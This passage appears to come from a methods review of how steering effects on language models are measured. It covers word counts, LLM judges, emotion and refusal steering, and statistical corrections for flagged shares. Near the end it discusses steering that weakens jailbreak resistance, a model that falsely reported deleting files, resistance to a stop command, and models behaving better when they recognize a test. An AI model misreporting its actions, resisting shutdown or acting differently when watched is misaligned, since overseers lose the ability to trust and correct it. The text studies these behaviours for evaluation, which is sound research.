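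They also steered four features on 100 math problems, 81 of which the unsteered model had solved. Steering the one feature that promotes "wait" lengthened responses by a median of 45% and lowered accuracy to 61%. With the three features that suppress it, accuracy was 79% to 84%. One feature can't represent all 50, and the lower accuracy doesn't prove that the model reconsidered less, because it may have reconsidered correct answers and abandoned them. But in this test, a rise in "wait" would have been a misleading sign of better reasoning.

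*ReflCtrl* (2025) tested steering away from reflection. It split each response into paragraphs, used keywords to sort them into reflection and other reasoning, and counted the tokens in each group. Steering cut reflection tokens by 75% to 85% and other tokens by only 34% to 44%. The paper concludes that steering specifically suppresses reflection.

Keywords can't establish that steering cut reflection more than other reasoning, because a reflective paragraph that loses its "Wait" is counted in the other group. Suppose a response has 36 tokens in paragraphs flagged as reflection and 64 in the rest, and steering reduces these counts by 80% and 39%. About 7 and 39 tokens remain, or 46 in total. The counts would be the same if steering had shortened everything equally, leaving about 17 tokens of reflection and 29 of other text, and 10 of the 17 were in paragraphs that had lost their keywords.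 The model certainly wrote less, but someone would have to read the unflagged paragraphs to find out whether reflection made up a smaller share of its reasoning.

### Does the word respond to mistakes?

A model can reason well without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues tested a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the low starting figure partly reflects the prompt format. The trained model wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, and no other phrase on the researchers' list of reflection openers replaced it.

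Kou and colleagues also devised a test that steering researchers could borrow. They take the first few correct steps of a solution and make a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continues both versions, and the researchers check whether a revision marker such as "wait" or "actually" appears within two sentences. This gives a hit rate $H$ after errors and a false-alarm rate $F$ after correct steps. Two standard measures from signal detection theory combine them:

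$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the marker better separates errors from correct steps. A lower $c$ means the model writes the marker more readily, whether or not the step is an error.

Suppose an unsteered model writes a marker after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps, so $d'$ is 1.10 and $c$ is 0.29. Steering raises these rates to 80% and 50%, which lowers $d'$ to 0.84 and $c$ to −0.42. A word count would show a large increase in apparent self-correction, even though the model's use of markers now distinguishes errors from correct steps less well.

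Kou and colleagues found a more favorable pattern in one real training run. As OLMo-3 went through reinforcement learning, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens. The increase reflected both a real improvement in how well the markers separated errors from correct steps and a greater readiness to use them overall. These results concern training, so they don't show that a steering vector has the same effect.

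### Anger, profanity and nonsense

Readers can judge a text's tone more easily than they can judge whether a model has reconsidered something. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, three people rated 80 sentences that Llama 3 70B had written in response to the prompt "Write one sentence." The raters didn't know how the researchers had steered the model, which was toward joy for half the sentences and toward anger for the other half. For half of each group, the researchers combined two vectors so that the path from one emotion to the other passed through neutral.

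The raters scored tone from 1 (strongly negative) to 10 (strongly positive) and coherence from 1 (unintelligible) to 10 (natural prose). The researchers also calculated the share of words that were in an English word list, and the share of those words that were also on a profanity list.

| | Joy, direct | Joy, through neutral | Anger, direct | Anger, through neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 7.88 | 6.70 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
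| Coherence | 8.68 | 8.22 | 2.47 | 2.40 |
| Real words | 100% | 99% | 46% | 53% |
| Profanity among real words | 0% | 0% | 41% | 43% |

The profanity count and the tone ratings both show that anger steering made the text much more negative. The raters' tone scores were also closely correlated, at 0.94 to 0.97. From these two measures alone, a researcher could easily conclude that the model had become angry. The other two rows show that more than half of the words in the text weren't real words, and that readers could barely understand the rest. The paper describes the output as "garbled profanity".

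The meaning of the anger score therefore depends largely on the loss of coherence. The vector pushed the model toward hostile vocabulary, since incoherence alone wouldn't fill a sentence with swear words. But an insult that a reader can't follow is poor evidence that the model would be hostile to a user. Joy steering doesn't have this problem, because nearly all of its sentences were fluent.

The word-based measures also miss one difference and suggest another that is doubtful. Profanity is zero in both joy conditions, although the raters found the direct version more positive by about two standard errors. In the anger sentences, the share of real words rises from 46% to 53% when steering passes through neutral. This suggests a slight repair, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and rated coherence didn't improve. A spell-checker is an easy way to detect a collapse, but it can't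 show that a text makes sense.

None of the 80 sentences came from the unsteered model, so the experiment compares joy with anger but doesn't measure how far either moved from the baseline. The researchers also removed candidates with problems such as broken tokens before the raters saw them, so the full output could be even less coherent.

### A classifier, VADER and another judge

Early work on style vectors relied on automatic scores, and Konen and colleagues said in 2024 that these scores showed only a general tendency. Their positive vector came from restaurant reviews. The steered model was asked about a typical family's day in 1980, and it described "great food", a "delicious breakfast" and a "great variety of flavours". The sentiment tool VADER would score all three phrases as positive, though the vector had changed the subject as well as the tone.

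*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 participants, who read text steered toward six emotions at eight strengths. Moderate steering, at a strength of about 0.15, reliably strengthened the target emotions that readers perceived, and the text stayed comprehensible. Steering strength had a large effect on perceived disgust and fear (partial η² of 0.616 and 0.540, on a scale from 0 to 1) and a small effect on perceived surprise (0.042).

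*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, from September 2026, had no human raters but compared three automatic measures. It steered Qwen2.5-Omni toward joy in four ways, and a trained emotion classifier and VADER largely agreed on which worked:

| Where the researchers added the joy vector | Change in classifier's joy probability | Change in VADER score |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, simpler vector | +0.573 | +0.242 |
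| Four layers, main vector | +0.549 | +0.201 |
| Layer 18 only | +0.152 | +0.143 |
| Layer 27 only | +0.021 | 0.000 |

The classifier and VADER give the same order but different effect sizes. For the main vector, steering at four layers instead of layer 18 alone makes the effect 3.6 times as large according to the classifier but only 1.4 times as large according to VADER. The paper's headline figure, that steering at four layers is about 26 times as strong as at layer 27, depends even more on the measure. Calculating it with VADER would mean dividing by zero. Even with the classifier, the figure is very unstable because the confidence interval for layer 27 includes zero. Both measures support the simpler conclusion that layer 27 was a bad place to steer.

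GPT-5.5 then rated steered responses to 150 prompts. It confirmed the joy effect, but those for sadness and anger nearly disappeared:

| Target emotion | Change according to classifier | Change according to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | +0.549 | +0.246 |
| Anger | +0.166 | +0.024 |
| Sadness | +0.101 | +0.023 |

The classifier figures come from 30 prompts, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But the classifier and GPT-5.5 scores also correlated weakly across individual responses to anger steering, with a rank correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.809 for joy. A researcher using only the classifier could report moderate control over anger, while one using only GPT-5.5 would probably say that anger steering hardly worked.

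The paper suggests that joy is easier to steer because it is the only one of the five emotions studied that is both pleasant and energetic. That might explain why the anger effect is weak, but it doesn't show which measure is right. VADER can't show this either, because it doesn't separate anger from sadness or fear, so someone has to read the responses to find out.

Incoherence probably doesn't explain the joy result. GPT-5.5's fluency score barely changed (−0.03), and the steered model solved about as many grade-school math problems as before, though it became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The paper reports these checks for joy but not for anger, where the measures give conflicting results.

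It also cites a mean correlation of 0.776 from Diallo and colleagues to support automatic emotion scores. That correlation is between human and automatic ratings of text quality, so it doesn't show that a classifier and human readers agree about anger. The correlations also varied widely, from 0.157 to 0.985.

### Steered summaries

Readers can check a summary against its source to see whether steering changed the facts as well as the tone. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025, published in a conference volume in 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered 13 models while the models summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. They scored sentiment with both VADER and a trained classifier. The table shows results for news summaries by a small Llama model, on a scale from −1 to 1.

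| | VADER | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at −2 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Steering at −1 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Prompt asking for a negative focus | −0.42 | −0.18 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Prompt asking for a positive focus | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Steering at +1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Steering at +2 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The VADER and classifier scores both rise steadily with steering strength, which supports the claim that steering changed the sentiment. They give different results on whether steering at −1 lowers sentiment more than a negative prompt does. Relative to the neutral summaries, the prompt lowered VADER's score by 0.40 and steering lowered it by 0.27. The prompt barely changed the classifier's score (−0.05), while steering lowered it by 0.19. The paper's main comparison averages the two measures, which gives −0.30 for both methods and hides this difference.

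One possible reason is that the prompt asked for "negative consequences, criticisms and concerns". A model could follow this instruction by using more negative words in an otherwise measured summary. The researchers checked their fluency, faithfulness and readability scores against an LLM judge, but not their sentiment scores, so the cause is unclear.

Braun and colleagues used several topic scores, and all of them rose when steering strengthened the target topic. For example, a score from a topic model went from 0.16 to 0.39 at strength 2, and one that matches the base forms of words went from 0.21 to 0.29. At strength 5, the scores fell as the text broke down. Their agreement is less reassuring because they all depend on the same topic model and its characteristic words, and the steering vectors came from descriptions of the same topics, with much the same vocabulary. For a topic about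 families, the top words include "children", "parents" and "birth", and the description mentions "giving birth, children and their parents". The scores may therefore largely count words that were used to build the vector.

Loss of coherence changes the conclusion most for toxicity. Steering the small Llama model at strength 2 raised one toxicity classifier's score to 0.27 and another's to only 0.04. The example summaries at high strengths show the model repeating a swear word over and over, so the higher score alone doesn't show that steering overcame the model's safety training. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering alone didn't reliably produce coherent toxic text. Combining it with a prompt that asked for toxic language did produce toxic summaries without a complete breakdown.

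Strong steering away from toxicity also ruined the text. A summary of an article about household energy bills turned into a loop of phrases such as "the supportive and the generous expressions". A toxicity classifier would not flag the summary as toxic, and VADER would probably rate it very positive.

Fluent summaries can also contradict their source, and these errors can affect the sentiment score. Braun and colleagues read 25 summaries from each condition and counted the contradictions. For the small Llama model, they found 4 without steering, 10 when steering toward negative sentiment and 9 when steering toward positive sentiment. For a larger Llama model, they found 1, 3 and 4, though all these samples are small. In one case, an article described how people had criticized the airline Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace, but the positively steered summary said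 that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A higher VADER score for that sentence would be accurate, but it would reflect a change in the reported facts as well as the tone.

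## Measures that look at the response or the action

Someone found the false claim about Finnair only by comparing the summary with the article. Researchers have several ways to examine more than a model's vocabulary, some of which take more effort than others.

| Measure | What it captures | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coding | How a careful reader understands the response | Readers' time | Readers disagree or share a mistake |
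| LLM judge | How another model rates the response | A human check of its ratings | Ratings depend on the judge model and its instructions |
| Trained classifier | Similarity to labeled examples | Labeling the examples | Steered text may look unlike the examples |
| Answer probabilities | Preference between fixed answers | Writing the questions | The preference may not carry over to free text |
| Task outcome | What the model did | Building a test environment | Few runs, or a model too damaged to act |

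Human ratings get expensive quickly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) used about 15,000 human ratings to score 1,200 single sentences for sentiment or toxicity, with 10 to 15 ratings per sentence. Most steering studies therefore use one of the cheaper measures.

### Multiple choice and open text

Of these measures, answer probabilities take the least effort because there is no free text to interpret. Researchers ask the model a question with options (A) and (B) and check whether steering makes it more likely to pick the letter that matches the target behavior.

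Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about this method in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They used Contrastive Activation Addition to make Llama 2 7B Chat more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction. They told the model that they wanted it to speak more formally and asked whether it authorized the change. The steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when given two options, but without the options it answered that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization".

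One prompt can't show how often the two formats disagree. The open answer is ambiguous, since a model that waits for authorization could be deferring to someone. But a researcher who saw only the multiple-choice letter would have reported a success. The vector also came from multiple-choice prompts, so testing it on multiple-choice questions is partly circular, like counting the words used to build a vector.

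Pres and colleagues propose four criteria for evaluating steering:

1. Test the model in open-ended text, as people will use it.
2. Consider how probable the model's words were, as well as which words it wrote.
3. Use a measure that allows comparison between different behaviors.
4. Compare with the unsteered model, especially where it doesn't already show the behavior.

The second criterion matters because a single response is only one sample of what the model might write. Pres and colleagues steered a model toward myopia (preferring immediate rewards) and asked it to choose between a car now and a better one in a year. It wrote that it would prefer the "latter". But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at that point, so another run could easily have produced "immediate".

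The third criterion is partly an objection to word counts. Pres and colleagues accept that counting Turner and colleagues' nine wedding words works for a topic, but abstract behaviors have no comparable set of words. A poor word list for one behavior would also make steering toward that behavior look weaker than it is.

Their own method uses 50 prompts for each behavior. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that shows the behavior and one that shows the opposite, and the researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. They focused on the pairs where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the target behavior. With the corrigibility vector, the opposing answers became slightly less likely, but the corrigible ones didn't become more likely.

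This method only partly meets the first criterion, because the steered model never writes anything. The model could assign GPT-4's corrigible answer a higher probability than before and still write something quite different. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's answers may not suit a test of Llama.

A newer comparison is more favorable to multiple choice. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models toward corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They mainly relied on an LLM judge that scored open-ended answers from 0 to 10, and used the probabilities of multiple-choice answers as a sanity check. For Llama 3.1 8B, corrigibility steering raised the probability of the corrigible option from 89% to 98% and the open-ended score by 1.68 points. The effect appeared in both measures, but Li and Kasneci had deliberately chosen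 behaviors that are easy to steer.

Li and Kasneci edited their steering vectors to make them safer. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the edited vectors kept only about three-quarters of the original vectors' positive effect on open answers, but the multiple-choice answer probabilities showed no loss. For two of the behaviors, the unsteered model already chose the target answer around 90% of the time, which left little room for a difference. But the probabilities also showed no loss for power-seeking, where the unsteered model chose the target answer 40% of the time.

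### Scoring success, fluency and side effects

Later benchmarks compare steering methods on a larger scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of several layers in two Gemma models. An LLM judge gives each steered response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for relevance to the user's instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

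$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If steering toward the Golden Gate Bridge made a model repeat the bridge's name for a whole page, a word count would be at its maximum, but the response should get 0 for fluency and therefore 0 overall.

A combined score of 1.5 could result from a weak concept or clumsy prose, so researchers should also report the three ratings separately.

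For each concept in AxBench, Wu and colleagues also pick the best steering strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half, so that a strength that did well by chance doesn't inflate the result. Prompting the model to include the concept scored higher than every steering method, and fine-tuning came second.

A separate part of AxBench tests whether methods can detect a concept in text, and some of its examples use a related word in the wrong sense. Steering researchers could use similar examples to test a lexicon or a judge. For a vector about rivers, for instance, a text about a savings bank should score zero.

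AxBench looks only at the response to the current instruction, so it can't detect that a vector for one behavior has changed another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, designed a benchmark for that problem, with 17 datasets. They steer a model to produce more harmful content, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then test it on all the other behaviors. Effectiveness is the average over the target behaviors of

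$$\frac{y' - y}{1 - y}$$

where $y$ is the score without steering and $y'$ is the score with it, both between 0 and 1. This is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Going from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, but so does going from 98% to 99%, so a tiny change near the ceiling can have a large influence on the average. "Entanglement" summarizes how much the scores for the other behaviors move.

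The benchmark uses a safety classifier to label harmful responses, LLM judges to rate hallucination and social behaviors such as sycophancy, and string matching to score multiple-choice answers. String matching is reasonable there because the model has only a few possible answers.

In both models tested, the most effective method also changed the other behaviors most. It removes a difference-of-means direction from the activations instead of adding one. Scores on tests of reasoning and factual misconceptions, which earlier studies often used to look for side effects, usually changed little. Sycophancy and the tendency to claim human-like traits changed more, so those tests alone would have missed much of the effect.

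SteeringControl leaves fluency out of both its summary scores. In the standard setup, Siu and colleagues instead discard directions that change the model's word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. They also cut responses off at 64 tokens and warn that this could hide what the model was going to do. For example, a response might promise to help but be cut off before it gives any harmful details.

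In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured behavior, coherence and ability on the same responses. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, to give two Llama models 14 styles, such as humorous or professional, while the models answered 171 exam questions. GPT-4o-mini judged behavior and coherence.

| | Behavior | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
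| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, steered | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, steered | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |

Steering had the best behavior scores. For the smaller model, however, humor steering cut accuracy to 32% and coherence to 1.4 out of 5, even though behavior scores for styles of this kind typically rose to between 4 and 5. The LLM judge apparently credited a response with a style even when the response made little sense. A high behavior score from an LLM judge therefore needs to be read alongside a coherence score, just as a word count does.

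Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues marked a response wrong if it lacked the required answer tag. But they found that such responses were usually incoherent too.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's October 2026 study is the broadest recent test of judge design. They combined ten models, four rating scales and three levels of instruction detail to make 120 judges. For sentiment, they also tested VADER and TextBlob, another lexicon tool. All errors are in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

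| | Gap between its average and the human average | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges (average of 120) | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| VADER | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| TextBlob | 0.02 | 1.46 |

The judges were far better on individual sentences, but the lexicon tools matched the human average at least as well. The lexicons' errors cancelled out because the sentences ranged from very negative to very positive. A lexicon that rates gloomy sentences too high and cheerful ones too low can get the average for the whole set exactly right but still understate the difference between a gloomy set and a cheerful set. This matters for steering researchers because they mostly compare averages.

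For toxicity, the average error was 0.61 for the judges, 0.97 for Perspective and 1.31 for Detoxify, another trained classifier. Both classifiers rated toxic sentences much too low. But changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly because of a scale from −3 to 3. If a steering study changed scales between conditions, this shift could look like an effect of steering.

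Judges with similar accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. On a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges decide whether answers to 600 hard questions matched the correct ones, and average accuracy was 96.5%. With the shortest instructions, 81% of the errors were wrong answers that a judge had accepted, compared with 52% for the longest instructions. If two judges are each wrong on 3.5% of responses, one could overstate a rate by 3.5 points and the other understate it by as much. Comparing a steered result from one judge with an unsteered result from the other could then show a seven-point difference even if steering had no effect.

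The accuracy figure is probably too high, because the reference labels came from the judges wherever at least 90% of them agreed. Neither task used text from a steered model, so the study can't show how judges handle repetition or half-broken sentences.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model to label steered responses as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. On 102 responses, a human annotator agreed with 94% of the model's labels.

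The annotator marked half of those responses (51) as corrupted, so the check included badly damaged text. That is a strength, but it also means that much of the 94% comes from recognizing nonsense. The published precision and recall imply that the judge was right on about 47 of the other 51 responses, or 92% (95% confidence interval roughly 81% to 97%). It labeled two concept-related and two corrupted responses as normal. The check had only one annotator and no breakdown by steering strength, so it can't show whether such errors cluster at the strengths where a concept first appears.

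Agreement between people and the judge can also vary a lot within one study. In the multilingual sentiment experiment, people confirmed far fewer of the judge's labels in Javanese than in English. A single accuracy figure for a judge is therefore of little use unless we know which responses people checked.

Many researchers check much less. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which researchers in leading journals used a language model as a measuring instrument. Eight had no reported validation, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind. For eight tasks, researchers validated the model against a ready-made tool such as LIWC, but in six of those nobody had validated the tool for the task. An LLM judge that agrees with an unvalidated word list may share its mistakes.

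Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that even agreement with people isn't enough to validate a model's labels, since the model may reach the same labels by using a feature that only correlates with the construct. In one study Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters judged from speed-date transcripts whether the two people were attracted to each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with one another but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

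The wording of the instructions can matter just as much. When researchers asked GPT-4 about one moral theme at a time, it found only 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as being about authority. When they listed all the themes at once, it marked far too many.

Such errors can differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. In the study of submissions on AI regulation, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found that business associations' submissions expressed more concern than their survey answers, by an average of one point on a six-level scale. Public authorities showed a smaller or opposite gap. Repeated runs did not reveal this difference because the language model gave nearly identical scores each time.

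When steering targets refusal, agreement with careful readers is strong evidence, because they can mostly tell from the response whether it refuses a request. Agreement is weaker evidence for corrigibility or deception, because claims about those behaviors are also about what the model would do next.

Pita recommends splitting a construct into parts, asking the judge model to quote evidence for each part, and combining the answers by a fixed rule. For hostility to the user, a judge could answer three questions: Does the text express anger? Is the anger the assistant's own? Is it aimed at the user? For the story about Marcus smashing a plate, the answers would be yes, no and no. A judge could still pick a quotation to justify a label it had reached some other way, but a human reader could check the quotation.

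### Harm outside the target behavior

Safety steering can succeed on its target behavior while seriously harming the model's other behavior. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. They then tested the models' general ability and fluency, their safety on harmful requests, and their safety when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) came before the harmful request.

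Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a difference-of-means vector designed to preserve proper refusals raised its compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 92%. Its rate of safe responses fell from 97% to 93% on plain harmful requests and from 55% to 27% on harmful requests that used jailbreaks. Testing only the plain requests would have missed the larger drop.

A broken model can also score well on safety. On a Qwen model, one of the five methods tested lost the least safety under jailbreaks and raised safety on plain harmful requests from 88% to 93%. But it also cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 62% to 33% and raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, from about 4 to 16. A model that can barely write is unlikely to give usable instructions for making a bomb, so interpreting its safety score requires Goyal and Daumé's tests of ability and fluency.

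Vectors unrelated to refusal can do similar damage. Li and Kasneci tested their corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness vectors against seven kinds of harmful prompt. For the larger Qwen model, the average share of prompts that produced an unsafe response rose from 9.0% to 26.8%. The rise was 1.4 percentage points for plain requests and 36.7 for prompts generated by AutoDAN, a jailbreaking program.

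To repair the vectors, Li and Kasneci searched for a direction whose removal would restore the probability of common refusal tokens, such as "cannot", at the start of the response. A short word list is useful here because the computer can calculate exactly how a small change to the vector affects those probabilities. Counting the same words afterwards would have been circular, so they measured safety with a separate LLM judge.

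They also limited how far the repair could raise refusals of harmless requests or weaken the intended behavior. Judged only by how rarely attacks succeeded, the best version of Llama's corrigibility vector was the one made without either limit, but it raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 percentage points and lowered the corrigibility score by more than 4 points out of 10.

### Scoring what the model does

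All of these measures score text or its probability. This is enough when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon. When a model can run commands or send messages, a safety claim is usually about what it does with that access. What the model writes may not match what it does, as in the earlier example of a model that falsely reported deleting files.

Researchers could test corrigibility, for instance, by giving a steered model a long computing job, telling it halfway through to stop, and checking the computer's log to see whether the job is still running.

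A log doesn't show why a job continued. The model may have used the wrong command by mistake rather than resisted correction. A model damaged by steering may also pass a safety test because it can't use its tools. The researchers should give the steered model a harmless task that needs the same commands. If it can no longer complete that task, passing the safety test is weak evidence that steering made it safer.

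Harmful actions may also be rare, and each run can take a long time. If the unsteered model misbehaves in 4 of 200 runs and the steered model in none of 200, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12 on Fisher's exact test). An action in one test environment can't show what the model will do in a very different one.

Tests of this kind have another problem if models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. Researchers can try to suppress this recognition by steering the model, then check whether it behaves worse. Counting remarks such as "this looks like a test" can be a misleading way to judge the steering. The table shows two possible outcomes of steering, using invented results for 100 runs in each condition.

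| | Runs that mention testing | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40 | 5 |
| Steered, outcome A | 5 | 5 |
| Steered, outcome B | 5 | 20 |

The count of remarks falls by the same amount in both outcomes. In outcome A, the model may still recognize the test without writing that it does, or recognition may never have affected its behavior. The count can't distinguish between these explanations.

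In outcome B, the model's behavior changed, but not necessarily because it stopped recognizing the test. Li and Kasneci's vectors weakened safety without targeting test recognition, so this vector might have done the same. A fair comparison would include several vectors of the same size for unrelated concepts. If those also led to about 20 forbidden actions, the experiment would give no reason to think that recognizing the test had been preventing such actions.

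## Designing a steering test around a word count

Researchers who can't read every response can count words in all of them and read a sample to estimate how often the count is wrong.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a steering vector makes a model refuse more requests for help with fraud. The team collects 2,000 responses without steering and 2,000 with it. Its list of refusal phrases matches 30% of the unsteered responses and 38% of the steered ones.

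### Decisions to make before generating text

The fraud team should first write down what counts as a refusal. In 29 of the 50 measurement tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed, researchers named their concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it. One prompt asked a model whether a post was offensive without explaining what "offensive" meant. The team might count any response that withholds the requested help as a refusal, including one that only changes the subject. The team also needs rules for partial help and a separate label for unusable text.

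Next, the team fixes the word list, scoring rule, layer and steering strengths, using prompts that won't appear in the test.

The next step is to choose a reference measure, which for refusals should be people reading the responses. Desai and colleagues recommend a written codebook, trained readers, several labels per response, and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. An LLM judge can do some of the labeling, but only after people have checked its labels on both steered and unsteered text.

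### Which responses to read

The team draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses at random from each condition, shuffles all 800, and hides the steering strength and the flag from the readers. Readers may still recognize some steered responses because the text is garbled. If the team tests more strengths, it needs a sample from each one. If that is too much reading, it is better to test fewer strengths than to assume that the error rates stay the same across strengths.

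Here are invented results:

| | Responses | Read | Refusals among those read | Weight | Estimated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, flagged | 600 | 200 | 186 | 3.0 | 558 |
| Unsteered, not flagged | 1,400 | 200 | 7 | 7.0 | 49 |
| Steered, flagged | 760 | 200 | 177 | 3.8 | 673 |
| Steered, not flagged | 1,240 | 200 | 72 | 6.2 | 446 |

Each response's weight is the number of responses it represents. The weights correct for the team's deliberate choice to read a larger share of the flagged responses than of the others. In the steered sample, 249 of 400 responses (62%) are refusals. After weighting, the estimate is 1,119 of 2,000 (56%). The estimate without steering is 607 of 2,000 (30%).

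The list's recall, calculated from the weighted numbers, falls from 92% (558/607) without steering to 60% (673/1,119) with it. Its false-positive rate rises from 3% to 10%.

If the team had read only the flagged responses, it would have missed most of this. It would have found that 177 of 200 steered flags were correct, but the 1,240 unflagged responses could have contained anywhere from 0 to 1,240 refusals, so recall could have been anywhere from 35% to 100%. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same problem in medical research, which arises because doctors usually run the confirming test only on people who have already tested positive.

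The estimated increase in refusals is about 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 31. The interval assumes that every response answers a different prompt. If the team instead sampled 20 responses to each of 100 prompts, the interval would probably be much wider, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) analyzed labels for individual steps in solutions to math problems, and allowing for similarities between steps from the same problem made the standard errors 3 to 3.5 times as large. The team can account for such similarities by resampling whole prompts to calculate the interval, keeping the steered and unsteered answers to each prompt together.

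### Correcting the flagged share

Later, the team might run the same vector on 2,000 new prompts without reading any of the responses. It can still estimate the refusal rate by solving the earlier equation for the flagged share:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

As before, $m$ is the flagged share, $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-positive rate and $p$ is the true refusal rate. This is the screening-test method mentioned earlier, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If the flagged shares are again 30% and 38%, the estimates are

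$$p_0 = \frac{0.30-0.03}{0.92-0.03} \approx 0.30 \qquad\qquad p_1 = \frac{0.38-0.10}{0.60-0.10} = 0.56$$

The formula adds nothing for the original responses, because weighting the labels already gives the same answer. It is useful for new responses because recall and the false-positive rate can stay the same when the refusal rate changes, while precision generally can't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the formula for this reason. The team still has to assume that the list's error rates are the same on the new prompts.

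A team that had validated the list only on unsteered text would get a very different answer for the steered responses:

$$\frac{0.38-0.03}{0.92-0.03} \approx 0.39$$

Refusals would seem to have risen by 9 points instead of 26. The correction would barely have changed the raw difference of 8 points, but it would have made the result look more trustworthy.

Finding no significant difference between the two sets of error rates doesn't justify using one set for both conditions. Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on math, where their true accuracy was almost identical. The difference in $r-f$ between the models was not significant for either judge. But correcting both models with one set of error rates put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected gaps were smaller, at 4.6 and 3.8 points.

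The formula also becomes unstable when $r$ is close to $f$. Its approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n_1}}{(r-f)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new responses, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of labeled non-refusals and refusals used to estimate the error rates. With 2,000 new responses and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is 2.0 points for the unsteered rate and 6.5 points for the steered rate. Nearly three-quarters of the variance in the steered estimate comes from uncertainty about recall, so labeling more refusals would reduce the error most.

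If steering had reduced recall to 30% and raised the false-positive rate to 20%, the standard error would be about 33 points, and the confidence interval would include every possible refusal rate. At $r=f$, the list flags refusals no more often than other responses, so the flagged share contains no information about refusals and the formula divides by zero. The estimate can also be negative if the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. This may happen by chance or because the error rates don't apply to the new text.

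### Combining human and automatic labels

Newer methods use automatic labels to make an estimate from human labels more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced one of them in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For a refusal rate, the estimate is

$$\hat p = m_{\text{rest}} + (\bar y - m_{\text{read}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of refusals among the responses that people read, $m_{\text{read}}$ is the share of those responses that the list flags, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ is the share it flags among the others.

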